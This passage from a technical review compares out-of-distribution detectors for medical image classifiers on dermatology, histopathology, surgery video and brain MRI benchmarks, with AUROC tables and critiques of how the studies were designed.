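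*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a feature-based method. The method finds the main directions in which ID features vary, then scores an image by its response in the remaining directions. On a dermatology collection with similar-looking classes, it did better on all three metrics than energy-based detectors and detectors that limit large activations, with settings chosen on ID images alone.

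How the task model was trained can matter more than the choice of detector. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied classifiers trained to represent dermoscopic images from ISIC and smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES indistinguishably, which developers do to make a classifier less dependent on the camera. On these classifiers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.40, and cosine and nearest-neighbour distances reached at most 0.42. These detectors therefore tended to rate the smartphone photographs as more typical of the training data than new dermoscopic images.

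The features still contained information about the difference between the two collections. Simple classifiers that Tran trained on labelled examples from both told them apart with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81. A detector without such examples evidently measured the wrong aspects of the features. Whether missing the difference is a failure depends on how well the task model diagnoses the smartphone photographs.

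### How far scores fall from foreign images to unknown diagnoses

Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) make the most direct comparison in *MARVEL*, testing the same classifiers on several kinds of OOD image. They trained six methods on ISIC 2019 with some diagnoses withheld, and gave every method everyday photographs as training outliers. Four of the methods (PASCL, EAT, PATT and COCL) were designed for collections with many rare classes. Their own method, MARVEL, combines three classifiers that favour common, intermediate and rare diagnoses respectively with a fourth that only separates ID images from outliers. The table gives AUROC.

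| Method | Withheld diagnoses | Near set 1 | Near set 2 | Synthetic corruptions | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.448 | 0.804 | 0.745 | 0.843 | 0.554 |
| PASCL | 0.447 | 0.940 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.986 |
| EAT | 0.478 | 0.878 | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.946 |
| PATT | 0.534 | 0.622 | 0.746 | 0.540 | 0.854 |
| COCL | 0.492 | 0.912 | 0.797 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| MARVEL | 0.540 | 0.988 | 0.870 | 0.964 | 1.000 |

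The average falls from 0.89 on everyday photographs to 0.49 on withheld diagnoses. At a threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution images, MARVEL accepts none of the everyday photographs but 94.7% of the images with withheld diagnoses, where random scoring would accept about 95%. The everyday photographs are an easy test because the methods were trained on similar photographs.

Detectors' results on corrupted images also poorly predicted their results on withheld diagnoses. PATT was the worst of the six on corrupted images but second best on withheld diagnoses. The corruptions were severe, with some images reduced to between 2% and 10% of their original resolution.

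Two details in the paper need checking before anyone reuses these numbers. The paper lists melanoma in both the ID and withheld groups and omits squamous cell carcinoma, one of the eight ISIC diagnoses. This is probably a misprint, but if melanoma was in both groups, it would have pulled the scores towards 0.5. The labels of the near sets may also be swapped. Anudeep and Sundaresan describe set 1 as PAD-UFES and set 2 as diabetic foot ulcers, but they list 2,298 images for set 2, which is the number of PAD-UFES images in Tran's study. MARVEL's score on the PAD-UFES smartphone photographs is therefore either 0.988 or, more likely, 0.870.

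Which family of detectors does best on foreign images depends on how the classifier was trained. In the comparison by Pacheco and colleagues, which used ordinary classifiers, the feature-based Gram-OOD* did best. Anudeep and Sundaresan compared scores on their own network, which was trained with outliers, and the confidence-based scores did best. Across the kinds of shift, the softmax score averaged 0.852 and energy 0.830, compared with 0.699 for nearest neighbours and 0.682 for Mahalanobis.

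No post-hoc family consistently leads on withheld diagnoses. Mahalanobis lost to Gram-OOD* on the ISIC unknowns and to softmax on the rare conditions in ordinary photographs, while all nine detectors tested by Di Salvo and colleagues scored close to chance. The highest scores, 0.79 for a single network and 0.83 for an ensemble, came from training on other rare skin conditions. With everyday photographs as the training outliers, all six methods in the table scored between 0.45 and 0.54. This contrast is only suggestive because the studies used different images, but it is consistent with the X-ray finding that detectors learn what their outliers have in common. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of training outlier on the same withheld skin diagnoses.

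## Histology: comparisons across tissues, stains and scanners

Chest X-ray and skin classifiers process a whole image at once. A scanned histology slide, which shows a thin slice of tissue, is too large for that because it may measure 50,000 by 50,000 pixels. Software cuts the scan into square patches, about 9,500 of them if each is 512 pixels wide, and discards the empty ones. Many detectors score single patches, so a further rule must combine the patch scores into a slide score.

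Slides also look different from one laboratory to another. The usual stain, H&E, colours cell nuclei blue with haematoxylin and most other structures pink with eosin. The shades vary with the laboratory's chemicals and procedure, and with the scanner model. Immunohistochemistry (IHC) staining uses antibodies to mark a chosen protein and looks quite unlike H&E.

### How patch scores become a slide score

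Suppose two slides have 1,000 patches each. Slide A has a faulty stain, and every patch gets an OOD score of 0.4. Slide B is ordinary except for a small unfamiliar tumour, so 980 patches score 0.1 and 20 score 0.9.

| Rule | Slide A | Slide B | Ranked as more unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all patches | 0.40 | 0.12 | A |
| Mean of the ten highest | 0.40 | 0.90 | B |
| Share of patches above 0.5 | 0% | 2% | B |
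| Share of patches above 0.3 | 100% | 2% | A |
| Mean of the ten lowest | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |

The patch detector is the same in every row. Even the two rules that count patches above a threshold disagree, because the thresholds differ. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to threshold rules because developers have to choose a new threshold for each task.

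Their own rule for patches resembles the last row. For each cancer the task model was trained to recognise, it averages the scores of the ten best-matching patches, then keeps the highest average. This helps when the tumour covers only a small part of the slide, because the surrounding tissue can't make the slide look unfamiliar. But slide B would pass easily, because a known lung cancer with a patch of something else beside it still has ten good matches.

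Rules based on the highest scores have the opposite weakness, at least when the score measures uncertainty. In *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023) found that many of the most uncertain patches lay at tumour borders, where a patch contains both tumour and normal tissue. Ordinary cancer slides contain many such patches.

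### Lymphoma, stray colon tissue and reconstruction

Early histology comparisons mostly tested detectors based on uncertainty. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) trained networks to tell normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer metastases, then tested them on lymph nodes containing lymphoma, which neither label covers. The AUROC was 0.868 for a deep ensemble, 0.883 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.917 for the best multi-head network.

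A multi-head network has several outputs that share most of their layers, so it needs only one pass per patch. A training loss that distributes the learning signal among the outputs improved detection. The thesis *Uncertainty estimation of weakly supervised predictive models for out-of-distribution detection* reports a similar benefit for networks that classify whole slides, with lung cancer as ID and brain tumours as OOD.

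The Linmans group's larger 2023 study, *Predictive uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, used two shifts, lymphoma in lymph nodes and bowel tissue in prostate biopsies. It scored slides by thresholding the entropy of their patches. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) criticises the prostate test. Bowel tissue can enter a prostate biopsy because the organs are adjacent, and it need not change the diagnosis. The paper argues that a good model should ignore this tissue, so flagging it is useful only if the model gets the biopsy wrong.

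That objection does not apply to lymphoma, where neither of the model's possible answers identifies the disease. Oh and colleagues also think that tissues as different as colon, prostate and lymph node are too easy to tell apart, as are the different dyes in Cao and colleagues' histology test.

The group then turned to reconstruction. *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (Linmans, Raya and colleagues, 2024) compared unsupervised detectors on patches. The group's diffusion model performed best, with AUROCs of up to 0.941 and 0.869 on two tests. It tended to replace abnormal tissue with more benign-looking tissue, as a reconstruction-based detector should. Supervised networks still performed much better. These scores do not show that reconstruction outperforms uncertainty-based detection, because the 0.917 for lymphoma comes from a different test.

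### Rejecting wrong predictions

A pathologist may care less about whether a slide is unfamiliar than about whether the model's answer is wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues tested how well wrong answers can be detected. They used the 50 lymph node slides in Camelyon17 that have annotated tumour regions, which come from five Dutch clinics with three types of scanner. They trained networks to find patches containing breast cancer, then tested them on slides from new clinics. In the weak shift, these clinics used a scanner that was already in the training data. In the strong shift, their scanners were new too.

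Besides ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, the study included test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of a patch, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each network weight and samples from it. The table gives the area under the accuracy-reject curve, which is the accuracy on the patches that remain after the most uncertain ones are rejected, averaged over all rejection rates.

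| Method | Weak shift: training clinics | Weak shift: new clinics | Strong shift: training clinics | Strong shift: new clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Ensemble | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| Dropout | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.886 | 0.961 |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.963 |
| Augmentation | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| Augmentation ensemble | 0.905 | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.955 |
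| Variational | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.895 | 0.964 |
| Variational ensemble | 0.918 | 0.946 | 0.896 | 0.974 |

Mehrtens and colleagues found that no method was best throughout. Under the strong shift, only 9 of the 28 pairs of methods rank in the same order at the training clinics and the new ones, so the ranking is closer to reversed than preserved. They recommend ensembles as the most consistent choice, and their accuracy results support this. The table supports it less well at the new clinics, where an ensemble beat the corresponding single model in only four of eight comparisons. Many of the gaps are also no larger than the variation between training runs.

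Every method scored higher at the new clinics than at the training clinics. The new slides may have been easier, since the test set for the training clinics had only six slides. Either way, a detector that flagged every slide from a new scanner would reject many correct predictions.

The metric has a drawback too, because it mixes the quality of the uncertainty score with the accuracy of the network. A network that is right 95% of the time and rejects patches at random scores 0.95. So does a network that is right only 70% of the time but rejects all of its errors first. Oh and colleagues use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead, which corrects for this:

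PRR = (A_random − A_detector) / (A_random − A_perfect)

Each A is the area under a curve that plots the remaining errors against the share of images rejected. The first network would have a PRR of 0% and the second 100%.

Mehrtens and colleagues also added wrong labels to the training data, flipping the labels of either a quarter of all patches or a quarter of the tumour patches on the annotated borders. Ensembles were generally more accurate than single networks, and augmentation had the best balanced accuracy. Dropout and variational inference were often worse than one plain network. No method prevented the large rise in calibration error when a quarter of all labels were wrong.

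The team predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of bowel cancer, from whole slides. Averaging the most confident 1% of patches gave a diagnostic AUROC of 0.624, while a network that learned how much weight to give each patch reached 0.717. Rejecting uncertain slides raised accuracy, and an ensemble again helped, but dropout did not. The test had only 60 slides, so small differences between methods mean little.

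Other studies agree more about ensembles. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) tested a change of medical centre and a rarer cancer subtype. Uncertainty estimates caught between 70% and 90% of the wrong predictions, and ensembles did slightly better than augmentation. *Can You Trust Predictive Uncertainty Under Real Dataset Shifts in Digital Pathology?* (Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues, 2020) also found ensembles best at catching errors, but the ensembles' uncertainty did not reveal every shift to another hospital or organ. *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (2022) is an exception, as it found that a method that accounts for distance from the training data did better than the commonly used ones.

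### One set of detectors, two different orders

Oh and colleagues tested the same detectors on OOD detection and error rejection, using two public collections of H&E images, one with eight types of breast tumour and the other with nine types of bowel tissue. For OOD detection, they withheld two breast classes or three bowel classes at a time. For error rejection, they corrupted the ID test images with blur, colour changes and other artificial faults, and checked whether each detector gave higher scores to the images the network misclassified.

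The table shows one of their networks, a transformer pretrained on everyday photographs. ViM is the detector that combines logits with features.

| Detector | Withheld breast tumours (AUROC) | Withheld bowel tissue (AUROC) | Breast errors (PRR) | Bowel errors (PRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.790 | 0.872 | 21% | 52% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.774 | 0.842 | 18% | 46% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.722 | 0.862 | 23% | 57% |
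| Maximum softmax probability | 0.686 | 0.860 | 42% | 75% |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 0.751 | 0.907 | 45% | 75% |
| Ensemble, disagreement only | 0.760 | 0.874 | 33% | 62% |

On the breast images, the order of ViM, Mahalanobis and softmax reverses almost completely between the tasks. Across all their networks, Oh and colleagues found that ViM was generally best for withheld classes, while ensemble entropy and softmax were best for errors. They argue that this is because features contain information about unfamiliar content that is lost in the output, whereas errors depend on how close an image is to a decision boundary, which the output shows directly. They suggest running ViM and softmax together, which did about as well as an ensemble but needs only one network.

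Disagreement between ensemble members, in theory the better sign of unfamiliarity, often did worse than plain entropy.

The ranking of the detectors also depends on the network. On withheld bowel tissue, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.878 with one pathology-pretrained network. With BiomedCLIP, a network pretrained on biomedical images and captions, it scored 0.742, the lowest of all the detectors. This benchmark uses single images and artificial faults, so it does not show how the detectors would rank on whole slides or real scanner changes.

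### Do pathology foundation models change the order?

Kahya and colleagues provide the largest comparison on whole slides, with 40 existing detectors and more than 14,700 slides. Their task model separates the two most common types of lung cancer. All the detectors use features from pathology foundation models trained on large collections of slides and written reports. One model produces a feature vector for each patch, and another produces one for the whole slide.

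Their own detector, ZIO, represents each known cancer c by a vector that combines one example slide with a written description:

w_c = norm(0.5 · w_image + 0.5 · w_text)

s(x) = −max_c (z · w_c)

Here norm scales a vector to length one, and z is the new slide's feature vector, scaled the same way. The score is high if the slide resembles neither cancer.

The first two columns below are averages of the published AUROCs on five sets of other cancers, from the pancreas (two sets), brain, colon and breast. The third column is for IHC slides. The second row is ZIO without the written description.

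| Detector | Slide features, other cancers | Patch features, other cancers | Patch features, IHC stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIO | 0.974 | 0.942 | 0.997 |
| One example slide per class | 0.952 | 0.835 | 0.918 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.939 | 0.749 | 0.549 |
| ViM | 0.870 | 0.808 | 0.715 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.792 | 0.622 | 0.434 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.790 | 0.626 | 0.693 |
| Energy | 0.784 | 0.582 | 0.669 |
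| ODIN | 0.734 | 0.585 | 0.725 |

Among the older detectors, Mahalanobis and ViM are still the best at detecting other cancers, much as they were on Oh and colleagues' withheld classes. Nearest neighbour drops to the level of softmax. With patch features, several detectors were worse at detecting a completely different stain than a different cancer, even though the change of stain is obvious to the eye.

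Combining images with text explains only part of ZIO's lead. Kahya and colleagues ran the older detectors on a ResNet-18, a small image-classification network trained on the foundation model's features, rather than on the features themselves. Comparing slides with a single example per class skips this step, and it beat a Mahalanobis detector whose classifier was trained on 1,293 slides. The extra network may have discarded useful information. A Mahalanobis distance on the original features would be a fairer comparison, and Di Salvo and colleagues have shown on chest X-rays that such detectors can do well. The older detectors also used a learned rule to combine patches, so the middle column reflects differences in combination rules as well as scores.

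The detectors' ranking changes again when the unfamiliar tissue also comes from the lung. The table gives AUROC with slide features. Outlier exposure used kidney cancer slides as training outliers.

| Detector | Non-cancerous changes | Benign conditions that mimic cancer | Rare lung cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIO | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.870 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.752 | 0.818 | 0.694 |
| ViM | 0.738 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
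| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.797 |

Outlier exposure was the best of the older detectors on benign tissue but the worst on rare cancers. However, all three OOD sets came from different collections than the ID slides, so some of the detectors' success may reflect differences between the collections. One of the OOD collections also contains common lung cancers, and scoring them would be a simple control for this.

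The influence of a slide's source is a particular worry with these features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that all of them strongly represent the medical centre a slide came from. Biological features outweighed the centre's signature in only one model, and only slightly. According to a figure caption reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues could identify the centre of most patches from the features of every model they tested in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025).

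On breast cancer, ZIO's AUROC was 0.951 for slides from the consortium that supplied the ID slides, and 0.955 and 0.957 for slides from two others, so a new source made almost no difference. The source may have mattered more for the Mahalanobis detector, which scored 0.911 on pancreatic cancers from the same consortium and 0.953 on those from another. Different patients could also explain that gap.

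When IHC replaced H&E as the familiar stain, ZIO performed poorly if given only written descriptions. With slide features, its AUROC on H&E slides of brain tumours was 0.147, which means it usually rated the H&E slides as more familiar than the IHC slides. Adding one example slide per class raised the AUROC to nearly 1. A hospital should therefore test a text-based detector on its own stains before relying on it.

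Uncertainty scores still seem useful for rejecting wrong predictions, even with foundation models. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) trained models on one Camelyon cohort and tested them on the other. The entropy of an ensemble's prediction helped to separate right answers from wrong ones despite the change of cohort.

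## Benchmarks that run many detectors on many datasets

Most of the comparisons so far used one kind of image, so a detector that led on chest X-rays or lung slides may just have suited those images. Gutbrod and colleagues built OpenMIBOOD to test detectors across unrelated kinds of image, and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets from histology, keyhole surgery and brain MRI. A multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis distance came first by a wide margin, and the five leading detectors were among the worst on everyday photographs. Both results depend heavily on which kinds of shift the test sets contain.

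### Three task models and fourteen datasets

OpenMIBOOD has three parts, each with its own task model and named after its ID dataset.

| | Histology (MIDOG) | Keyhole surgery (PhaKIR) | Brain MRI (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell dividing cells from look-alikes and other tissue | Name the instrument in a video frame | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition |
| ID test images | 251 crops from five slides | 427 frames from one operation | 181 scans |
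| Covariate-shifted ID | The same tumour type, imaged differently | Medium and heavy smoke | T2-weighted MRI; a different scanner |
| Near-OOD | Six other tumour types, from people and dogs | Other instruments, from three collections | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cells with another stain; breast cells drawn through a needle | Bowel polyps; eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

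The team removed some obvious signs that an image is OOD. It cropped out the black borders common in two of the other surgery collections and realigned the brain scans from a scanner that stores them in a different orientation. Many other differences remain, because most of the OOD images come from other institutions.

The ID test sets are small and narrow. All the ID surgery frames come from a single gallbladder removal, so if that operation looks unusual, every detector's AUROC on surgery will be lower. Gutbrod and colleagues also trained each task model only once, so the results do not show how much the ranking would vary between training runs.

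### How the leading detectors work

The single-layer Mahalanobis detector measures distance in the features just before the logits. The multi-layer version repeats the measurement in every layer l and adds up the results:

dₗ(x) = minⱼ (fₗ(x) − μₗⱼ)ᵀ Sₗ⁻¹ (fₗ(x) − μₗⱼ)

s(x) = Σₗ wₗ · dₗ(x)

A logistic regression fits the weights wₗ that best separate ID from OOD validation images. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later layers more to features specific to the task.

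The choice of validation images affects which OOD images the detector catches, as a made-up example shows. Suppose familiar slides have a distance of 3 in an early layer and 2 in a late one. Slides from a new scanner have distances of 9 and 2, while slides of a new tumour on the old scanner have 3 and 4. If most of the OOD validation images come from new scanners, the regression will put nearly all the weight on the early layer. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the familiar slides score 3.2, the new scanner 9.2 and the new tumour 3.4, so the detector catches the new scanner but misses the tumour because its score is so close to that of the familiar slides.

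ViM starts from a simpler detector called Residual. Training features usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Residual keeps only the directions of least variation, the columns of a matrix R, and measures how far a new image extends along them:

r(x) = ‖Rᵀ f(x)‖

For instance, if two features are always nearly equal in the training images, an image with values 3 and 3 has a residual of about 0. An image with values 3 and 1, which are ordinary individually but unusual together, has a residual of 2/√2, or about 1.4.

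ViM treats this residual as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class and compares it with the real logits:

s(x) = α · r(x) − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The constant α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. The second term is the energy score at a temperature of 1, so ViM flags an image if its features are unusual, its logits are low, or both.

### The ranking and how it changes between images

Gutbrod and colleagues rank the detectors by their average AUROC on the near-OOD sets because they consider missing a near-OOD image the more dangerous error. The table shows nine of the 24 detectors. SCALE enlarges a network's activations before computing the energy score.

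| Detector | Near-OOD average | Histology, near | Histology, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain, near | Brain, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 0.961 | 0.918 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| ViM | 0.807 | 0.627 | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.553 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Residual | 0.798 | 0.658 | 0.924 | 0.770 | 0.573 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Single-layer Mahalanobis | 0.786 | 0.632 | 0.909 | 0.765 | 0.515 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
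| Nearest neighbour | 0.716 | 0.616 | 0.902 | 0.554 | 0.378 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| SCALE | 0.597 | 0.557 | 0.820 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.843 | 0.982 |
| ODIN | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.851 | 0.418 | 0.718 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.532 | 0.559 | 0.809 | 0.502 | 0.325 | 0.535 | 0.784 |
| Energy | 0.488 | 0.569 | 0.845 | 0.402 | 0.343 | 0.494 | 0.697 |

The average false-positive rates are further apart. At a threshold that catches 95% of near-OOD images, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector wrongly flags 12% of ID images, ViM 49% and the softmax baseline 92%. The paper's definition of this metric is ambiguous, but the 95% must refer to OOD images because the published rates are multiples of one over the number of ID test images (1/427 for each surgery dataset and 1/181 for each brain dataset).

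The ranking below first place depends strongly on the images. ODIN is 19th of 24 on near-OOD surgery frames and second on far-OOD ones. The nearest-neighbour detector scores 0.902 on far-OOD histology, 1.000 on far-OOD brain scans and 0.378 on far-OOD surgery, where it usually rates images of polyps and eye operations as more familiar than images of a gallbladder removal. On surgery, 19 of the 24 detectors do worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, so the near and far labels are a poor guide to difficulty there.

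The feature-based detectors also vary widely. On near-OOD surgery frames, the six average 0.707 but range from 0.503 to 0.971. The single-layer Mahalanobis detector's lead on surgery comes from two small collections. On the largest collection, Cholec80, which also shows gallbladder removals, it scored 0.583 against 0.617 for softmax.

### A winner that mostly recognises scanners

Gutbrod and colleagues mark the winning result as "potentially misleading". The reason can be seen in the histology images, where two of the seven near-OOD groups differ from the training slides only in tumour type. They came from the same institute, scanner and staining protocol. The table gives average AUROCs, calculated from the published scores.

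| Change from the training slides | Multi-layer Mahalanobis | Residual | ViM | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging only (covariate-shifted ID) | 0.992 | 0.603 | 0.597 | 0.534 |
| Tumour type and imaging (five groups) | 0.995 | 0.682 | 0.652 | 0.555 |
| Tumour type only (two groups) | 0.726 | 0.597 | 0.563 | 0.569 |

The multi-layer detector finds a change of imaging almost perfectly, whether or not the tumour is new. When only the tumour changes, it has to flag more than 80% of the familiar images to catch 95% of the new ones, which is still the best result of the 24 detectors. The other 23 score between 0.54 and 0.60 on the same images. Among them, feature-based detectors average 0.574 and confidence-based ones 0.565, so the advantage of feature-based detectors nearly disappears.

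The team attributes the winner's success to the early layers, where a change of scanner or stain is easiest to detect. Intensity histograms similarly do well on real scans from new sources. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. A hospital whose task model fails on a new scanner would want those scans flagged. But under the later OpenOOD rule, which counts covariate-shifted images as ID, the multi-layer detector would probably do badly, because it would give most images of familiar tumours from a new scanner a higher OOD score than images of new tumours from the old one.

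Most of the brain results have a similar weakness. The stroke and tumour scans come from other collections, and the tumour scans had already been preprocessed with another group's software. ViM's AUROC of 0.98 for strokes may therefore partly reflect the source of the scans, especially since it also scored 0.98 on scans of ordinary study participants from a different scanner.

### Why classifiers were more confident on unfamiliar images

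In the surgery tests, the classifier was often more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, although confidence-based detectors rely on the reverse. When it identified a grasper, its average probability was 79% in ID frames and 94% in footage of robotic surgery on pigs. The features of the robotic instruments clustered near those of graspers, and Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the classifier assigns that label to any instrument that does not clearly belong to another class. It also labelled many polyp images "no instrument" with more confidence than it had on ID frames without an instrument.

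A classifier's high confidence can be justified in such cases. A polyp image usually contains no surgical instrument, so "no instrument" is correct, even though the image would not occur in a gallbladder operation. Labeling a stroke patient's scan "Alzheimer's disease" or "cognitively normal" is harder to justify, but the brain classifier's outputs for the normal class were nearly the same for stroke scans as for ID scans. In both cases, the confidence reflects the task the classifier was trained for, which did not require it to detect unfamiliar content.

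The remedies can be unpredictable, as ODIN's results on surgery show. Tuning set ODIN's temperature to 1, so it differed from the softmax baseline only in its small change to the input. That change raised the AUROC on polyps from 0.285 to 0.835, but it made an already poor ranking worse on robotic instruments, where the AUROC fell from 0.346 to 0.186. On CheXpert, too, ODIN's whole advantage came from the input change.

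Smoke caused another reversal, with an AUROC on medium-smoke frames of 0.24 for the nearest-neighbour detector and 0.46 for the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often faint and far from the instrument, in areas the classifier makes little use of. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but is unlikely to explain one as low as 0.24.

The way the videos were split is a better explanation. The smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied training images, while the clean ID test frames come from an operation that was not used in training. A smoky frame from a training operation may well be closer to the training data than a clean frame from a new patient. The same problem could lower the classifier's confidence on the ID frames and contribute to the other reversals on surgery. A fair test would compare smoky and clean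 frames from the same operation, one not used in training.

The paper's account of ViM on this test also conflicts with its own results. The text describes Residual as robust to medium smoke and ViM as much worse because it includes the energy score, but the detailed results give ViM 0.636 and Residual 0.391. The averages in the main results match the detailed results, so the mistake is probably in the text and its accompanying figure.

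### What tuning on near-OOD images does to the order

Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on validation images from the near-OOD test datasets, which a hospital would rarely have in advance. The tuning also helps some detectors more than others. The softmax baseline has nothing to tune, and the nearest-neighbour detector has one setting, k, chosen from 11 values. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector uses regression to fit a weight for every layer, which makes it partly a trained classifier of known outliers. In histology, about four-fifths of the near-OOD crops come from tumours imaged with a different scanner or stain, so giving the early layers more weight would probably help the regression separate them.

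Tuning cannot explain all of the detector's success, since the detector also scored at least 0.985 on far-OOD images, which were not used for tuning. But those images look very different from the training images. On medium smoke, a subtle change also missing from the tuning data, the detector scored below chance. The natural control would be to fit the weights on some near-OOD datasets and test on the others, much as Cao and colleagues did with their outliers.

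The single-layer Mahalanobis detector gives better evidence for feature-based detection, because it had no settings to tune and still beat the softmax baseline by 25 points on the near-OOD average. ViM may be slightly underrated. On all three medical benchmarks, the best value found for its one setting was the largest allowed, so a wider search might have found a better one.

### Is the order really reversed on everyday photographs?

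Gutbrod and colleagues compared their ranking with results for the same 24 detectors on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The near-OOD images there show objects from other classes. "Textures", one of the far-OOD sets, contains pictures of surface patterns. Numbers in brackets are ranks out of 24. ASH and NNGuide, like SCALE, combine features with the energy score.

| Detector | Medical near-OOD | ImageNet near-OOD | ImageNet against Textures |
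|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 0.961 (1) | 0.545 (23) | 0.933 |
| ViM | 0.807 (2) | 0.721 (19) | 0.980 |
| Residual | 0.798 (3) | 0.484 (24) | 0.878 |
| Single-layer Mahalanobis | 0.786 (4) | 0.554 (22) | 0.898 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.716 (5) | 0.711 (20) | 0.971 |
| SCALE | 0.597 (10) | 0.814 (1) | 0.976 |
| ASH | 0.576 (12) | 0.796 (2) | 0.979 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.532 (17) | 0.760 (12) | 0.824 |
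| NNGuide | 0.516 (20) | 0.777 (3) | 0.952 |

The top five detectors on the medical benchmark are all among the bottom six on ImageNet. Across all 24 detectors, 92 of the 276 pairs have the same order on both benchmarks, a Kendall's tau of −0.33. This reversal comes entirely from those five. Among the other 19 detectors, 86 of 171 pairs keep their order, almost exactly the half expected of unrelated rankings. For those 19, a good result on photographs therefore does not predict how they will rank on medical images.

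Gutbrod and colleagues say that detectors using features work better on medical images, while those using probabilities or logits work better on photographs. The claim about photographs is slightly imprecise, because the four best detectors on ImageNet's near-OOD sets all combine features with logits. The team suggests that the difference may arise because medical images vary less. The average standard deviation of pixel intensity is about 0.15 in the histology and surgery images and 0.23 in ImageNet. With less variation and only a few classes, the training features may form compact groups that make outliers easier to detect.

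The benchmark does not test this reasonable guess, because medical images and photographs also differ in the number of classes, the amount of training data and the kind of shift. The kind of shift seems to explain much of the difference. ImageNet's near-OOD sets mostly change the object, whereas most of the medical near-OOD sets change the equipment or source as well. When the shift on ImageNet is an obvious change of appearance, as with Textures, all five medical leaders beat the softmax baseline and ViM is the best of all 24 detectors. When only the tumour type changes in histology, most of the leaders' advantage over softmax disappears. Both results fit an explanation based on whether the shift changes appearance or content better than one based on whether the images are medical.

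Errors in the photographic test sets are a less likely cause. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that more than half the images in some popular OOD sets for ImageNet contain an object from one of the ID classes. It introduced a cleaner set, NINCO, which is one of the two near-OOD sets in the comparison. Both Mahalanobis detectors and Residual are still among the four worst on NINCO alone.

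A detector's performance also depends on the task model. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) traces poor detection in some ImageNet classifiers to two training techniques, label smoothing and mixup. Both lower the largest logit more for ID images than for OOD ones, which weakens any detector that relies on logits. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) finds, on small photographs, that which detectors work depends largely on the learned features. Under stronger shifts, NNGuide was among the best detectors on convolutional networks but not on a transformer. OpenMIBOOD used one convolutional network per task, so its ranking of detectors might change with a different architecture.

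ViM comes closest to working everywhere, scoring 0.807 on the medical near-OOD sets and 0.721 on ImageNet's. In a separate study, *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ViM was the best existing detector on images of skin disease and bowel tissue, although the paper's own method, which trains on artificial OOD examples, did better.

### Newer tests of confidence-based detectors

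Confidence-based detectors have since also performed poorly in a task with no diagnostic classes. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted how long patients with head and neck cancer would survive or remain free of three kinds of recurrence. They used 2,366 planning CT scans from one collection and divided them by a recorded scanner setting. Each setting has 100 ID and 100 OOD test scans. The table gives AUROC for three detectors. GEN is a variant of softmax entropy.

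| Setting | Training and ID scans | OOD scans | Energy | Dropout | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.976–1.172 mm | 0.805–0.969 mm | 0.394 | 0.535 | 0.541 |
| Exposure time | 1,000 ms | 1,831–2,289 ms | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.422 |
| Slice thickness | 2 mm | 2.5 mm | 0.459 | 0.478 | 0.484 |
| Tube current | 300 mA | 305–490 mA | 0.420 | 0.471 | 0.507 |

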